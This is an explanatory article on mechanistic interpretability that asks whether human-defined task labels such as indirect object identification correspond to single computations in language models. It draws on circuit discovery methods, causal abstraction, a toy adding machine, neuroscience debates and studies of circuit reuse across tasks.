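# Whether human-defined task categories correspond to units of model computation

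## Circuits, tasks and the workflow that joins them

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that examines and alters what happens inside a neural network to try to work out how it computes its outputs. Work on language models usually begins with a task label. A researcher names something the model can do, such as adding two numbers or refusing a harmful request, collects prompts that fit the label, and looks for the part of the model that does the task. People choose these labels, and training fits the model's internal numbers to its data without using them, so researchers have to find out whether a given label matches one computation inside the model.

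The most studied task label is indirect object identification, or IOI. Two prompts that carry it are "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Both should continue with "Mary", and an English speaker would barely notice the difference. Researchers call the first pattern ABBA and the second BABA, counting the answer as the last letter. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) defines ABBA prompts as those where the indirect object comes first, and BABA prompts as those where the subject, which is the repeated name, comes first. A model could reach "Mary" by the same steps in both cases or use a different routine for each order, and its answers alone would not reveal which. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) report in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* that the circuits they traced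 in GPT-2 depend heavily on name order.

### The model as a graph

A transformer language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit, which is higher for more probable tokens. For each token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which starts as a numerical code for the token and its place in the text. Each layer then adds to these numbers. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the ones before it, then copies information from wherever the weight is greatest. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks transform the information at each position separately.

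These components add to the stream and never overwrite it, so the stream at any depth equals the starting code plus the sum of everything the components have written so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats this additivity as central because it lets a researcher break the model's work into separate contributions. It also makes it natural to draw the model as a graph, with heads and MLP blocks as the nodes. Each component's input is the sum of all earlier outputs, so an edge runs from each earlier component to each later one, and a researcher can change one term in one sum while leaving the other connections unchanged. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 such edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads in each.

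A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that a researcher considers responsible for some behaviour. Barez and colleagues use "mechanism" for the organised process that produces the behaviour and treat a circuit as a description of it. The distinction matters here because researchers can describe the same mechanism with different circuits, or combine two mechanisms in a single circuit.

### Patching and ablation

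Researchers learn what a component does by interfering with it. In patching, they run the model on one prompt, replace an internal activation with its value from another prompt, and observe how the output changes. For an IOI prompt, the other prompt is usually a near-copy without the crucial information. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which makes the model about equally likely to predict "John" and "Mary". If patching an edge from the Sally run into the John run removes the preference for "Mary", that edge carried information the model uses to produce the preference. Patching an edge is more precise than patching a whole node because it changes what one later component receives from the node, rather than what every later component receives.

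Ablation removes a component's contribution, and there are several ways to do it. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a reference set of prompts, and resample ablation, which is the same as patching, uses its value on one other prompt. The choice affects what a circuit has to contain. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference prompts. Every IOI prompt calls for a name, so under mean ablation the machinery for outputting some name survives even if the circuit leaves it out. Zero ablation removes that machinery unless the circuit includes it. Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were identical. They conclude that the ablation partly determines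 the task. The label "IOI" therefore defines the task less precisely than it appears to, regardless of whether the model treats all the prompts alike.

### From a label to a single circuit

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, described the procedure that earlier circuit studies had followed but not stated. A researcher chooses a behaviour, a dataset and a metric, decides how finely to divide the model into a graph, and then uses patching to remove the parts the behaviour does not need. *MechRL* (2026), which automates the last step with reinforcement learning, notes that researchers settle the first two steps once per behaviour and repeat only the search through the edges.

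Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that circuit studies never specify a task formally. The task is a human concept, and a dataset of inputs and expected outputs stands in for it. Each input also needs a counterfactual partner, which narrows the task further. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, give the example of an IOI prompt whose counterfactual replaces one name with a random one. The model's task is then to prefer the right name to a random name, which is different from producing the right name.

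The next step is to score every edge on every example. The direct method patches one edge at a time and measures how much the metric changes, which takes more than thirty thousand runs per example for GPT-2 small. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once, using two forward passes and one backward pass. For each edge, it multiplies the difference in signal between the two prompts by the output's sensitivity to small changes in that signal.

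The estimate can miss important effects because EAP measures the steepness only at the original prompt, where the response may be flat even though a larger change would matter a great deal. Hanna and colleagues introduced EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients), which blends the two prompts' numerical codes in several proportions, measures the steepness at each blend, and averages the results. Five blends were enough in their tests. Across six tasks, the scores correlated with true patching effects at above 0.8, and the resulting circuits usually preserved more of the model's behaviour than EAP's did. IOI was an exception. With the difference between the two names' logits as the metric, EAP-IG circuits levelled off at about 0.6 of the model's behaviour, while circuits built from real patching passed 0.8.

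The researcher then averages each edge's scores over the dataset to reduce noise specific to single examples, as Barez and colleagues explain. This is sensible if the examples differ only by noise. To see what can happen when they differ in other ways, consider these invented scores for four edges, in a dataset that is half ABBA and half BABA.

| Edge | Score on ABBA prompts | Score on BABA prompts | Average |
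|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

Edge 1 matters equally on every prompt, while edges 2 and 3 each matter for only one name order. All three have the same average score, so all three enter the circuit. Edge 4 affects every prompt, but it helps on one name order and hurts on the other. These effects cancel in the average, so the edge is left out. A route that the model uses on only one prompt in twenty is also likely to be left out, because a score of 0.8 on those prompts averages to 0.04 across the set.

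The researcher ranks the edges by their averaged scores and keeps the top ones, usually the smallest set that reproduces enough of the model's behaviour. Rai and colleagues give the usual threshold as 80 per cent or more on prompts held back for testing. Hanna and colleagues aimed for 85 per cent using one or two per cent of the edges. The ACDC algorithm of Conmy and colleagues instead starts at the output and works backwards, deleting each edge whose removal changes the model's predictions by less than a set amount. Other methods use gradient descent to learn which parts to mask out. All these methods differ in speed and in the quality of the circuits they find, but each normally takes one dataset and returns one circuit.

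### Testing faithfulness

The test of the finished circuit is its faithfulness. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit, runs the model on the test prompts, and sees how much of the behaviour remains. In the form that Mueller and colleagues and Rai and colleagues use, the score is

f = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

where m is the metric, C is the circuit, "full" is the untouched model and "empty" is the model with every component ablated. For IOI the metric is commonly the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Say the full model favours "Mary" over "John" by 3.0, the empty circuit still leans towards "Mary" by 0.5, and the circuit alone favours "Mary" by 2.5. Then f = (2.5 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5) = 2.0 / 2.5 = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80 per cent of the behaviour that the ablation can destroy. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full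 model and 0 means that it does no better than nothing. Neither is a limit. A circuit that leaves out components working against the right answer can favour "Mary" by 3.5, which gives f = 1.2.

Measuring faithfulness does not reveal the problem in the table above, because the test prompts come from the same mixture as the prompts used to compute the scores. If the circuit contains both the ABBA route and the BABA route, the route each test prompt needs is intact, so faithfulness is high. Faithfulness is also normally averaged over prompts, and Miller and colleagues found that the best-known IOI circuit was faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

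The workflow assumes one computation per task when it uses the label to decide what goes into the dataset, and again when it averages over the examples as if each were a repeat of the same event. It then cannot return two circuits even if two exist. Rai and colleagues call the approach hypothesis-driven, because it rests on an unstated hypothesis that none of its steps test. Conmy and colleagues try to guard against this by advising researchers to choose a clearly defined behaviour, so as to isolate one algorithm. They also describe researchers repeating the steps with slightly different datasets until the explanation satisfies them. But that precaution relies on human judgement of what counts as clearly defined, and IOI is already among the most clearly defined language tasks.

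### The IOI circuit of 2022

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the circuit that later work uses as its standard example. The team studied GPT-2 small on prompts from 15 sentence templates, each in both name orders, with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 examples, the model preferred the right name 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The team chose the task partly because a simple recipe solves it: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the remaining one.

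They found the circuit by hand, working back from the output with path patching, a form of patching that follows a component's effect along chosen routes. Three classes of attention head match the recipe:

- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend back to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream.
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the end of the prompt. They pick up that information and pass it to the name-mover heads, steering them away from "John".
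- Name-mover heads, also at the end, attend to the name that remains and copy it to the output.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Induction heads, with the help of previous-token heads, detect the repeated name by a second route. Negative name-mover heads lower the logit of the right answer. Backup name-mover heads take over the copying when the regular name movers are ablated, so ablating all the regular ones reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent.

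With everything outside the circuit mean-ablated, the logit difference was 87 per cent of the full model's 3.56, a gap of 0.46. That percentage is a plain ratio of averages, without the empty-circuit baseline in the formula above. Wang and colleagues also found that the circuit and the model stayed alike when both lost the same heads, for most sets of heads. A deliberate search for bad cases found sets where the two differed by as much as 3.09, so the model has resources for this task that the circuit lacks.

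One of their experiments bears directly on the pair of prompts about Mary and John. The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for the position of that name's first occurrence. To separate them, the team swapped the first two names in each prompt, which turns ABBA into BABA and the reverse, and patched the heads' output from the swapped prompt into the original. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, meaning that the model now favoured "John". The same heads therefore work in both orders, but their output in one order is wrong for the other. One could call this a single computation with a different value filled in, like a function called with a new argument. Someone who identifies a computation by the signals that pass between its parts might count two. Wang and colleagues in effect took the first view and published one circuit for both orders.

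### Lumping and splitting

A task label can misfit the model by lumping different mechanisms together or by splitting one mechanism into several. If GPT-2 had separate routines for ABBA and BABA prompts, "the IOI circuit" would lump them. Hanna and colleagues built one dataset in which the model completes the end year of a war, which must come after the start year, and another in which it completes the top of a price range. A researcher could treat these as two tasks, but if the model compares the numbers in the same way in both, the two names split one mechanism. A label can also do both, if it covers two routines and shares one of them with another label. It is disputed how far lumping and splitting are matters of fact rather than convention. *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, a paper in the philosophy of science, argues that convention always plays some part in deciding when two mechanisms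 are of the same type.

Researchers cannot detect either fault from one circuit found on one dataset. They have to find circuits on separate sets of prompts and compare them. The most common measure is Jaccard overlap, the number of parts that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 50 have an overlap of only 50 / 150, or 0.33, even though half of each circuit's edges are shared. The alternative is to test for transfer by running the circuit from one set of prompts on the other set and measuring its faithfulness there. The two measures can disagree because Jaccard overlap counts every edge equally, while the model depends on some edges more than others. Hanna and colleagues single out the edge from the input to the first MLP block. A circuit can fail completely without this edge, even though it is only one of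 hundreds in a typical circuit.

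## What would make two inputs cases of one computation

Jaccard overlap and transfer measure how similar two circuits are, but they don't settle which kind of similarity makes two prompts cases of one computation. There are at least five candidates. Roughly from coarse to fine, two prompts could follow the same input-output rule, go through the same algorithm (the same steps in the same order), or depend on the same components, the same edges or the same signals. Two inputs can meet one of these standards and fail another, even in a machine simple enough to describe completely.

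### An adding machine with two methods

Imagine a machine that adds two whole numbers below 100. Its reader takes in the numbers, and a switch checks whether both are below 20. If they are, the switch passes them to a lookup table that stores the answer to every such sum, and a writer prints the answer. Otherwise the switch passes them to a column adder, which works digit by digit from the right. The adder looks up the sum of each pair of digits in the same table and holds the carried 1 or 0 in a carry cell for the next column.

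Adding 8 + 7 takes one step because the lookup table holds the answer, 15, which the writer prints. For 48 + 37, the column adder looks up 8 + 7, keeps the 5, and puts the 1 in the carry cell. It then looks up 4 + 3, adds the carried 1 to get 8, and passes 85 to the writer.

Both sums follow the same input-output rule, since the machine prints the correct total each time. They use different algorithms, because the machine looks up the small total in one step but works out the large one by a procedure with a carry. The components give a less clear answer. The small sum depends on four of them (reader, switch, lookup table, writer) and the large sum depends on all six, so the Jaccard overlap is 4 / 6, or 0.67. The small sum uses three edges and the large sum uses seven, but they share only the edge from the reader to the switch, so the overlap is 1 / 9, or 0.11. A researcher who compared components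 would probably report one mechanism with some extra parts, while one who compared edges would report two mechanisms.

The sums 48 + 37 and 52 + 31 both go through the column adder along the same seven edges, but the carry is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. If "same signal" means the same value, these are two computations, and almost every sum becomes a computation of its own. A more useful test is whether an edge transmits the same kind of information in both sums, in this case the carry from the units column. By that standard, the two sums are one computation with different values, and ABBA and BABA can charitably be read the same way.

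| Standard | 8 + 7 and 48 + 37 | 48 + 37 and 52 + 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Same input-output rule | One computation | One |
| Same algorithm | Two | One |
| Same components | Unclear (overlap 0.67) | One |
| Same edges | Two (overlap 0.11) | One |
| Same signals | Two | One by kind of content, two by value |

The order from coarse to fine is only approximate. Suppose an engineer builds a machine with two identical column adders and sends each sum to one or the other depending on whether its first number is odd or even. Odd and even cases then follow the same algorithm but use different components. In the original machine, 8 + 7 and 48 + 37 follow different algorithms but use mostly the same components. So whether two inputs share components does not settle whether they share an algorithm. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, advise researchers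 to treat the level of description as a hypothesis, since an account can remain stable at the level of the algorithm while the components change.

### Why "the same algorithm" has no agreed definition

Most people who ask whether two prompts share a computation probably mean the algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the three levels of analysis that the vision scientist David Marr set out in 1982: what a system computes and why, what algorithm and representations it uses, and how it is physically implemented. They argue that an explanation of a network has to match it at the level of the algorithm, so an explanation that reaches the right outputs by the wrong steps fails. The usual faithfulness score compares only outputs, so it cannot detect this failure.

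Computer science has no ready test either. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* describes two extremes. One treats every program as its own algorithm. The other treats any two programs that perform the same operation as the same algorithm, which would merge quicksort and mergesort, two quite different ways to sort a list. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025) rejects the second extreme with a starker example, in which a fast method for finding the lowest-weight set of links that connects a network gives the same answers as trying every possibility but has a plainly different structure.

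Between the extremes, people draw the line in different places. An earlier paper with the same title, *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008), gives reasons to doubt that "the same algorithm" has a single definition. One of its examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Textbooks also use his name for a version that divides where he subtracted. Whether the two versions are the same algorithm depends on whether division counts as a single step or as shorthand for many subtractions.

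Researchers can get around this by writing down one particular algorithm, with its intermediate values, and testing whether it describes what happens inside the model on both inputs. If it does, the inputs share that algorithm at that level of detail, though they may differ in other ways.

### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Causal abstraction is the standard way to run this test. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains it with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y and then adds z.

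1. Write the hypothesis as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from earlier ones. Here there is one intermediate variable, S = x + y, and the output is S + z.
2. Pick a place in the network that might hold S. This pairing of variables with places is called an alignment.
3. Take a base input, such as (1, 2, 3), and a source input, such as (4, 5, 6). In the causal model, replace the base's value of S, which is 3, with the source's, which is 9. The output changes from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12.
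4. Do the same to the network by patching the activation at the chosen place from the source run into the base run.
5. Check whether the network now outputs 12, and repeat for many pairs of inputs.

Each swap is an interchange intervention, which *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) identifies as another name for patching. Circuit studies usually measure whether patching changes the output and by how much. What is new here is that the algorithm predicts a specific answer, 12, which is not the correct total for either input. A network that the swap had merely disrupted would be unlikely to produce it.

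Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network gives the predicted output. Each inserted activation comes from a real input, so the test does not cover internal states that no input produces. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) defines a weaker relation for this case, interchange abstraction, which requires the algorithm to match the network only on states that actual inputs create.

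Models rarely represent a variable in a single neuron, so researchers often use distributed alignment search, which learns a set of directions in activation space that behaves as the variable should. A low score can therefore mean that the proposed algorithm is wrong or that the search missed where the model represents the variable.

### Algorithms that hold for only some inputs

For the adding machine, the test takes the column method as the hypothesis and the carry as the variable. The carry from 52 + 31 is 0. If we copy that 0 into 48 + 37, the machine prints 75, as the column method predicts. If we copy it into 8 + 7, the column method predicts 5, because the units column gives a 5 and nothing carries over. The machine prints 15, because the route it takes for small numbers doesn't use the carry cell.

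Suppose that half the test sums are small, that half the sums of each size would carry a 1 from the units column, and that the carry cell holds 0 when idle. Swaps between two large sums make up a quarter of all swaps and always succeed. In the other three-quarters, the machine gives the predicted answer only when the carries happen to agree, which is half the time. The accuracy is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. That score could easily be taken to mean that the column method roughly describes how the machine does every sum, when in fact it describes half the sums exactly and is wrong about the rest.

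Geiger and colleagues therefore looked for the largest set of inputs on which an algorithm holds without exception. They studied networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using sentences full of words like "every", "some" and "not". Their candidate algorithm compared matching phrases and combined the results. They tried the swap on all million ordered pairs of 1,000 examples and linked two examples if the swaps in both directions gave the predicted output. The algorithm holds on the largest set in which every example is linked to every other. In a network based on the language model BERT, which got 88 per cent of test questions right, this set was a substantial part of the data for almost every step of the algorithm. It was much smaller in an older type of network that got 46 per cent right.

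Such a set can also arise trivially. In the adding machine, all the sums with no carry form such a set, because swapping one carry of 0 for another never changes anything. Geiger and colleagues exclude such sets by requiring at least one swap that should change the output.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, go further and assign different inputs to different algorithms. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. Up to layer 4 they could locate each number separately, and by layer 11 they could locate only the full total. In between, several hypotheses about which numbers the model had already added were each partly right. To illustrate their method, they describe a combined model that chooses its algorithm based on the first number. It adds the first two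 numbers first if that number is 3 or less, the last two first if it is from 4 to 6, and all three at once if it is larger. They invented this example rather than finding it in GPT-2, but it has the same form as the adding machine.

A combined model also needs somewhere to put the inputs that no algorithm fits. These go to a trivial model, which states only that the inputs determine the output. It is always accurate and explains nothing. Pîslar and colleagues define the strength of an explanation as

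strength = 1 − (inputs left to the trivial model / all inputs)

and they set it against interchange accuracy. Demanding more accuracy means leaving more inputs unexplained. The effect was large in their second task, in which GPT-2 small evaluated 64 logical formulas built from "and", "or" and "not". At perfect accuracy, the single algorithms each covered half the formulas or fewer, while one combination covered 75 per cent and another covered 88 per cent. When the required accuracy fell to 0.8, every algorithm covered every formula, alone or combined. On the same data, then, a researcher could report that one algorithm explains the whole task or that it explains at most half of it, and both reports would be correct at their own threshold. In the addition task, combining algorithms likewise helped at accuracies of 0.9 and above and made no difference at 0.8.

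These results do not show that GPT-2 small has separate routines for different inputs. The test covers one layer at a time, and the model might follow the same steps on every input but complete them a layer earlier on some. The procedure could also overfit, because it assigns inputs to algorithms according to which swaps succeeded. If the inputs in each group had nothing else in common, the grouping would be little help in predicting what happens on new inputs.

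Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, address the second problem. They group inputs by whether their swaps succeed, then train a classifier to predict the group of unseen inputs. In one test, they asked Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google model, to retrieve a name or object from a list of ten short statements, such as one about John filling a cup with beer. The hypothesis was that the model tracks the position of the relevant statement. Only 24 per cent of pairs passed the test in both directions. The passes were concentrated among questions about the first three statements and the last, and a rule based on position alone also worked well on new prompts. The hypothesis therefore explains only some of the cases labelled "retrieving an item from a list". The method finds where a hypothesis fails but does not supply a replacement, so it leaves open how the model answers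 questions about the middle six statements.

Such a split can also appear when the hypothesis lacks a step, as another experiment by Li and colleagues shows. They trained GPT-2 small to evaluate formulas of the form "(A and B) or C", which have the same truth table as "(A or C) and (B or C)". At one place in the network, an activation behaved like the final answer in about 78 per cent of swaps. The inputs fell into two groups, according to whether "A and B" was true, and swaps worked well within each group and badly between them. When the researchers added "A and B" as an intermediate value and repeated the analysis, they arrived at a single algorithm for all inputs, the first formula. The analysis therefore also distinguished the two formulas, which comparing answers could not do. A clean split is evidence for two computations only after a researcher has tried to repair the hypothesis by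 adding a missing step.

### Divided and parallel procedures

The adding machine has divided procedures, meaning that different inputs go through different ones. A machine could also have parallel procedures that act together on every input. For example, it could estimate the rough size of every total with one procedure, work out the last digit with another, and combine the results. Although this machine contains two procedures, it treats 8 + 7 and 48 + 37 alike by any of the standards above, so a label that covers both does not lump different computations together.

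Cutting an edge can distinguish divided procedures from parallel ones. In the machine with divided procedures, cutting the edge from the lookup table to the writer causes errors on small sums but not large ones, and cutting the edge from the column adder to the writer does the reverse. In the machine with parallel procedures, cutting either route causes errors on sums of every size. But if each parallel route can produce the answer alone, as the backup name-mover heads in GPT-2 partly can, cutting one may have no visible effect.

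Ablating whole components can mislead. Removing the lookup table from the original machine ruins every sum because the column adder also uses it, so a researcher who ran only this test might conclude that the machine has one procedure. Real models can also fall between the two types, with several routes active on every input in varying proportions.

### The same problem in neuroscience

Philosophers and neuroscientists have argued about the same question in brains for decades. They too identify a mechanism by the phenomenon it produces, so the choice of phenomenon determines which parts belong to the mechanism (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*). If someone chose "sums that end in 5" as the phenomenon in the adding machine, they would find pieces of both routes, and the resulting diagram would describe neither 8 + 7 nor 48 + 37. William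 Bechtel and Robert Richardson call the remedy "reconstituting the phenomenon", which means redefining it in light of what turns out to produce it.

Burnston (2022), in *Cognitive Ontologies, Task Ontologies, and Explanation in Cognitive Neuroscience*, asks whether everyday categories such as "memory" and "attention" correspond to distinct mechanisms in the brain or need revision. The evidence for a neat match is poor. *How to build a cognitive ontology* describes a many-to-many relation between categories, laboratory tasks and brain data. For example, researchers measure working memory with several tasks that may make different demands, such as repeating a list of digits or continually updating one. They also use a single card-sorting task to measure both working memory and the ability to switch between tasks.

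Brain areas do not correspond to categories either. Russell Poldrack warned in 2006 that activity in an area does not show which mental process is under way, because most areas take part in many. Michael Anderson's theory of neural reuse (2010) holds that the brain commonly puts the same circuits to new uses. Cathy Price and Karl Friston had proposed in 2005 that an area's functional label should fit all the tasks that engage it. The adding machine's lookup table is also reused, so the label "stores the answers to small sums" describes its role in 8 + 7 but misses its role in 48 + 37.

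One reply is to revise the categories until they match the mechanisms. Viola, in *Carving Mind at Brain's Joints*, calls the search for one-to-one matches a "new phrenology" and considers rethinking both the mental and the neural side. Dewhurst, in *Folk psychological and neurocognitive ontologies*, raises the more drastic option of replacing everyday psychological categories altogether. The case for revision is strongest where similar behaviour has different causes. Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to small movements of the questioner's head. Anyone who classified this as arithmetic would wrongly expect him to answer correctly when he couldn't see the questioner.

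The other reply is that mechanisms cannot settle the matter alone, because whether two mechanisms count as the same depends on the purpose of the comparison. Francken, Slors and Craver (2022), in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms*, show how this becomes circular. In one psychological task, people must stop a movement on a signal. In another, they must press a button on the opposite side from the stimulus. To find out whether both tasks measure the ability to inhibit a response, a researcher might check whether they engage the same brain mechanism. No two brain events are physically identical, so the researcher has to decide which differences to ignore. The researcher also has to decide which parts belong to the mechanism and which are background conditions. Both decisions depend on what the mechanism is supposed to explain, which was the original question.

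Francken and colleagues do not consider this circularity fatal. They expect scientists to repeatedly revise tasks, categories and mechanisms, using each to correct the others. They also accept that several ways of grouping mechanisms can be legitimate at once, provided that each is consistent with the actual causes. *Mechanisms and natural kinds* addresses the consequence more directly, expressing doubt that mechanisms can provide an objective way to choose between rival scientific categories.

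Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that interpretability has inherited these problems, and that researchers often choose a level of description only because earlier studies used it. Language models are far easier to examine than brains, since a researcher can record every activation and repeat any run exactly, but the researcher must still choose how to describe the computation. A standard transformer runs all its attention heads and MLP blocks on every prompt, so every prompt literally uses the same components. Saying that a prompt "uses" a particular head therefore has to mean that the head matters to the output, and whether it does depends on the metric, the type of ablation and the threshold.

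Whether two inputs count as cases of one computation depends on the purpose of grouping them, but once that purpose is fixed, the answer is a matter of fact. For example, someone who wants to know whether damage to the column adder will affect 8 + 7 needs to know the edges, and can be wrong about them. On this view the two replies are compatible, because the purpose determines the standard and the evidence then shows whether a category needs revising.

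### What each standard predicts

A label implies different predictions under each standard. In the table below, a "group" is any part of the dataset that the model might process with a different mechanism, such as the ABBA prompts.

| Standard | Expected if the label names one computation | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output rule | Answers follow one rule in every group | One group follows a different rule |
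| Algorithm | Swapping intermediate values gives the predicted output, within groups and between them | Swaps succeed within groups and fail between them, even after attempts to add a missing step |
| Components | Circuits from different groups share most components, and ablating one affects every group | Ablating a component damages one group and spares another |
| Edges | Circuits share most edges, and a circuit from one group stays faithful on the others | Circuits fail to transfer |
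| Signals | An edge carries the same kind of information in every group, so its content can move between them | Content from one group misleads the model in another |

Overlap and transfer need a baseline, because circuits found on two random halves of the same group will differ somewhat due to noise. An overlap of 0.5 between the circuits for ABBA and BABA prompts would count against a single mechanism if the circuits for two halves of the ABBA prompts overlapped by 0.9, but would mean little if those also overlapped by 0.5.

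Results under different standards can also conflict even when the measurements are correct. If two groups share few components but swaps between them succeed, the model is probably running one algorithm in different places. If they share most components but the swaps fail, the model may use the same parts in different procedures, as the adding machine does with its lookup table. The same tests apply to splitting, with two labels in place of two groups.

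## How far circuits overlap within a task and between tasks

If a task label corresponds to one computation, circuits for different prompts with that label should be very similar, and circuits for unrelated labels should be less similar. Several teams have tested this by finding circuits for many prompts or tasks and counting the parts they share. The result depends on the size of the parts, the scoring method and the cut-off, and changing these can sometimes reverse the conclusion.

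### An early case of reuse

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared IOI with Colored Objects, a task whose prompts list three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ask for the colour of one of them. The wording has nothing in common with IOI, but both tasks require the model to pick one of several words in the prompt and copy it. They used GPT-2 medium, because GPT-2 small does badly on the colour questions, and found the important attention heads by path patching. At a cut-off of the top 2 per cent, the two circuits contained 32 distinct heads in total and shared 25 of them, an overlap of 0.78.

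The other seven heads account for the main difference between the tasks. In IOI, three inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, and a negative mover head lowers that name's score. In the colour questions, three content gatherer heads bring information about the question to the mover heads, which directs them towards the right colour. When the team stopped these three heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6 to 35 per cent, about the same as guessing randomly among the three colours.

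The best evidence for a shared mechanism came from an intervention. The inhibition heads are active on colour prompts, but they spread their signal over right and wrong colours alike. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to act as they do in IOI, accuracy on the colour questions rose to 93.7 per cent, and the later heads responded as expected from the IOI circuit. This result supports a common algorithm much better than the overlap figure of 0.78 does, and Merullo and colleagues acknowledge they have no exact way to quantify overlap.

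The 0.78 figure should also be compared with the overlap between unrelated tasks in the same model. The paper's one comparison comes from a different model, GPT-2 small, where a published circuit for comparing years shares almost no heads with the IOI circuit. The patching also covered only attention heads, so the figure leaves out the MLP blocks.

### Reuse within a task and damage between tasks

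Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, made the comparison on a larger scale. They used six tasks:

- adding two-digit numbers
- evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)"
- IOI
- multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects
- the easy and the challenging parts of ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions (counted as two tasks)

They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They scored the models' parts with both EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient in EAP-IG with a rule for passing importance back from layer to layer.

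Instead of averaging scores over a dataset, Li and Subramani found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, made up of the top-scoring 10 per cent of parts. The task's circuit then consists of every part that appears in at least half of these. Reuse is the share of a single prompt's circuit that the task's circuit covers, averaged over prompts:

reuse = average of (parts in both circuits / parts in the prompt's circuit)

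If 17 of the 20 parts in a prompt's circuit are also in the task's circuit, reuse for that prompt is 0.85. If each prompt's circuit were a random 10 per cent of the model's parts, almost no part would appear in half the circuits, and reuse would be close to zero.

They then ablated each task's circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. Removing any tenth of a model lowers accuracy, so they used two comparisons. In the first, they removed a random set of the same size, with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks, to test whether the circuit matters more than a random selection. In the second, they removed the circuit of each of the other five tasks. The specificity gap is the loss of accuracy from removing a task's own circuit minus the average loss from removing another task's. If accuracy on addition falls 60 points without its own circuit and an average of 58 without another task's,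 the gap is 2 points.

| Parts counted | Scoring method | Median reuse within a task | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

When circuits are made of attention heads and MLP blocks, prompts for the same task have very similar circuits, as expected if the task category corresponds to a unit of computation. But removing another task's circuit hurts performance on a task about as much as removing its own. When circuits are made of neurons, removing a task's circuit mostly hurts that task, but the circuit contains only a small fraction of the neurons the model uses on any one prompt. Mean ablation gave the same contrast. With EAP-IG, the gap between the effects of removing a task's own circuit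 and another task's was 1.6 points for heads and MLP blocks, compared with 36.1 for neurons.

The random control shows that the component circuits are important. Removing one found by EAP-IG reduced accuracy more than removing a matched random set did, by an average of 56 per cent of the model's original accuracy. Under RelP, the difference was only 11 per cent. However, the parts that EAP-IG picks out are important to nearly every task.

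Most of these parts are MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks, and a 10 per cent circuit contains about 24 components. On every task, at least 20 of those were MLP blocks on average, so the circuits could not differ much. Li and Subramani found identical circuits for IOI and Boolean logic in the Gemma models. But a whole MLP block can serve different procedures, like the lookup table in the adding machine, so identical circuits do not show that these models evaluate "true and false" in the way they choose between Mary and John.

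The Llama models have many more heads, so their circuits could vary more. Even so, 17 components of Llama-3.2-3B appeared in all six task circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of these heads sends about three-quarters of its attention to the token that marks the beginning of the text. Another attends heavily to the digits in addition, the truth values in logic and the names in IOI, so it seems to have a general role in finding the relevant words.

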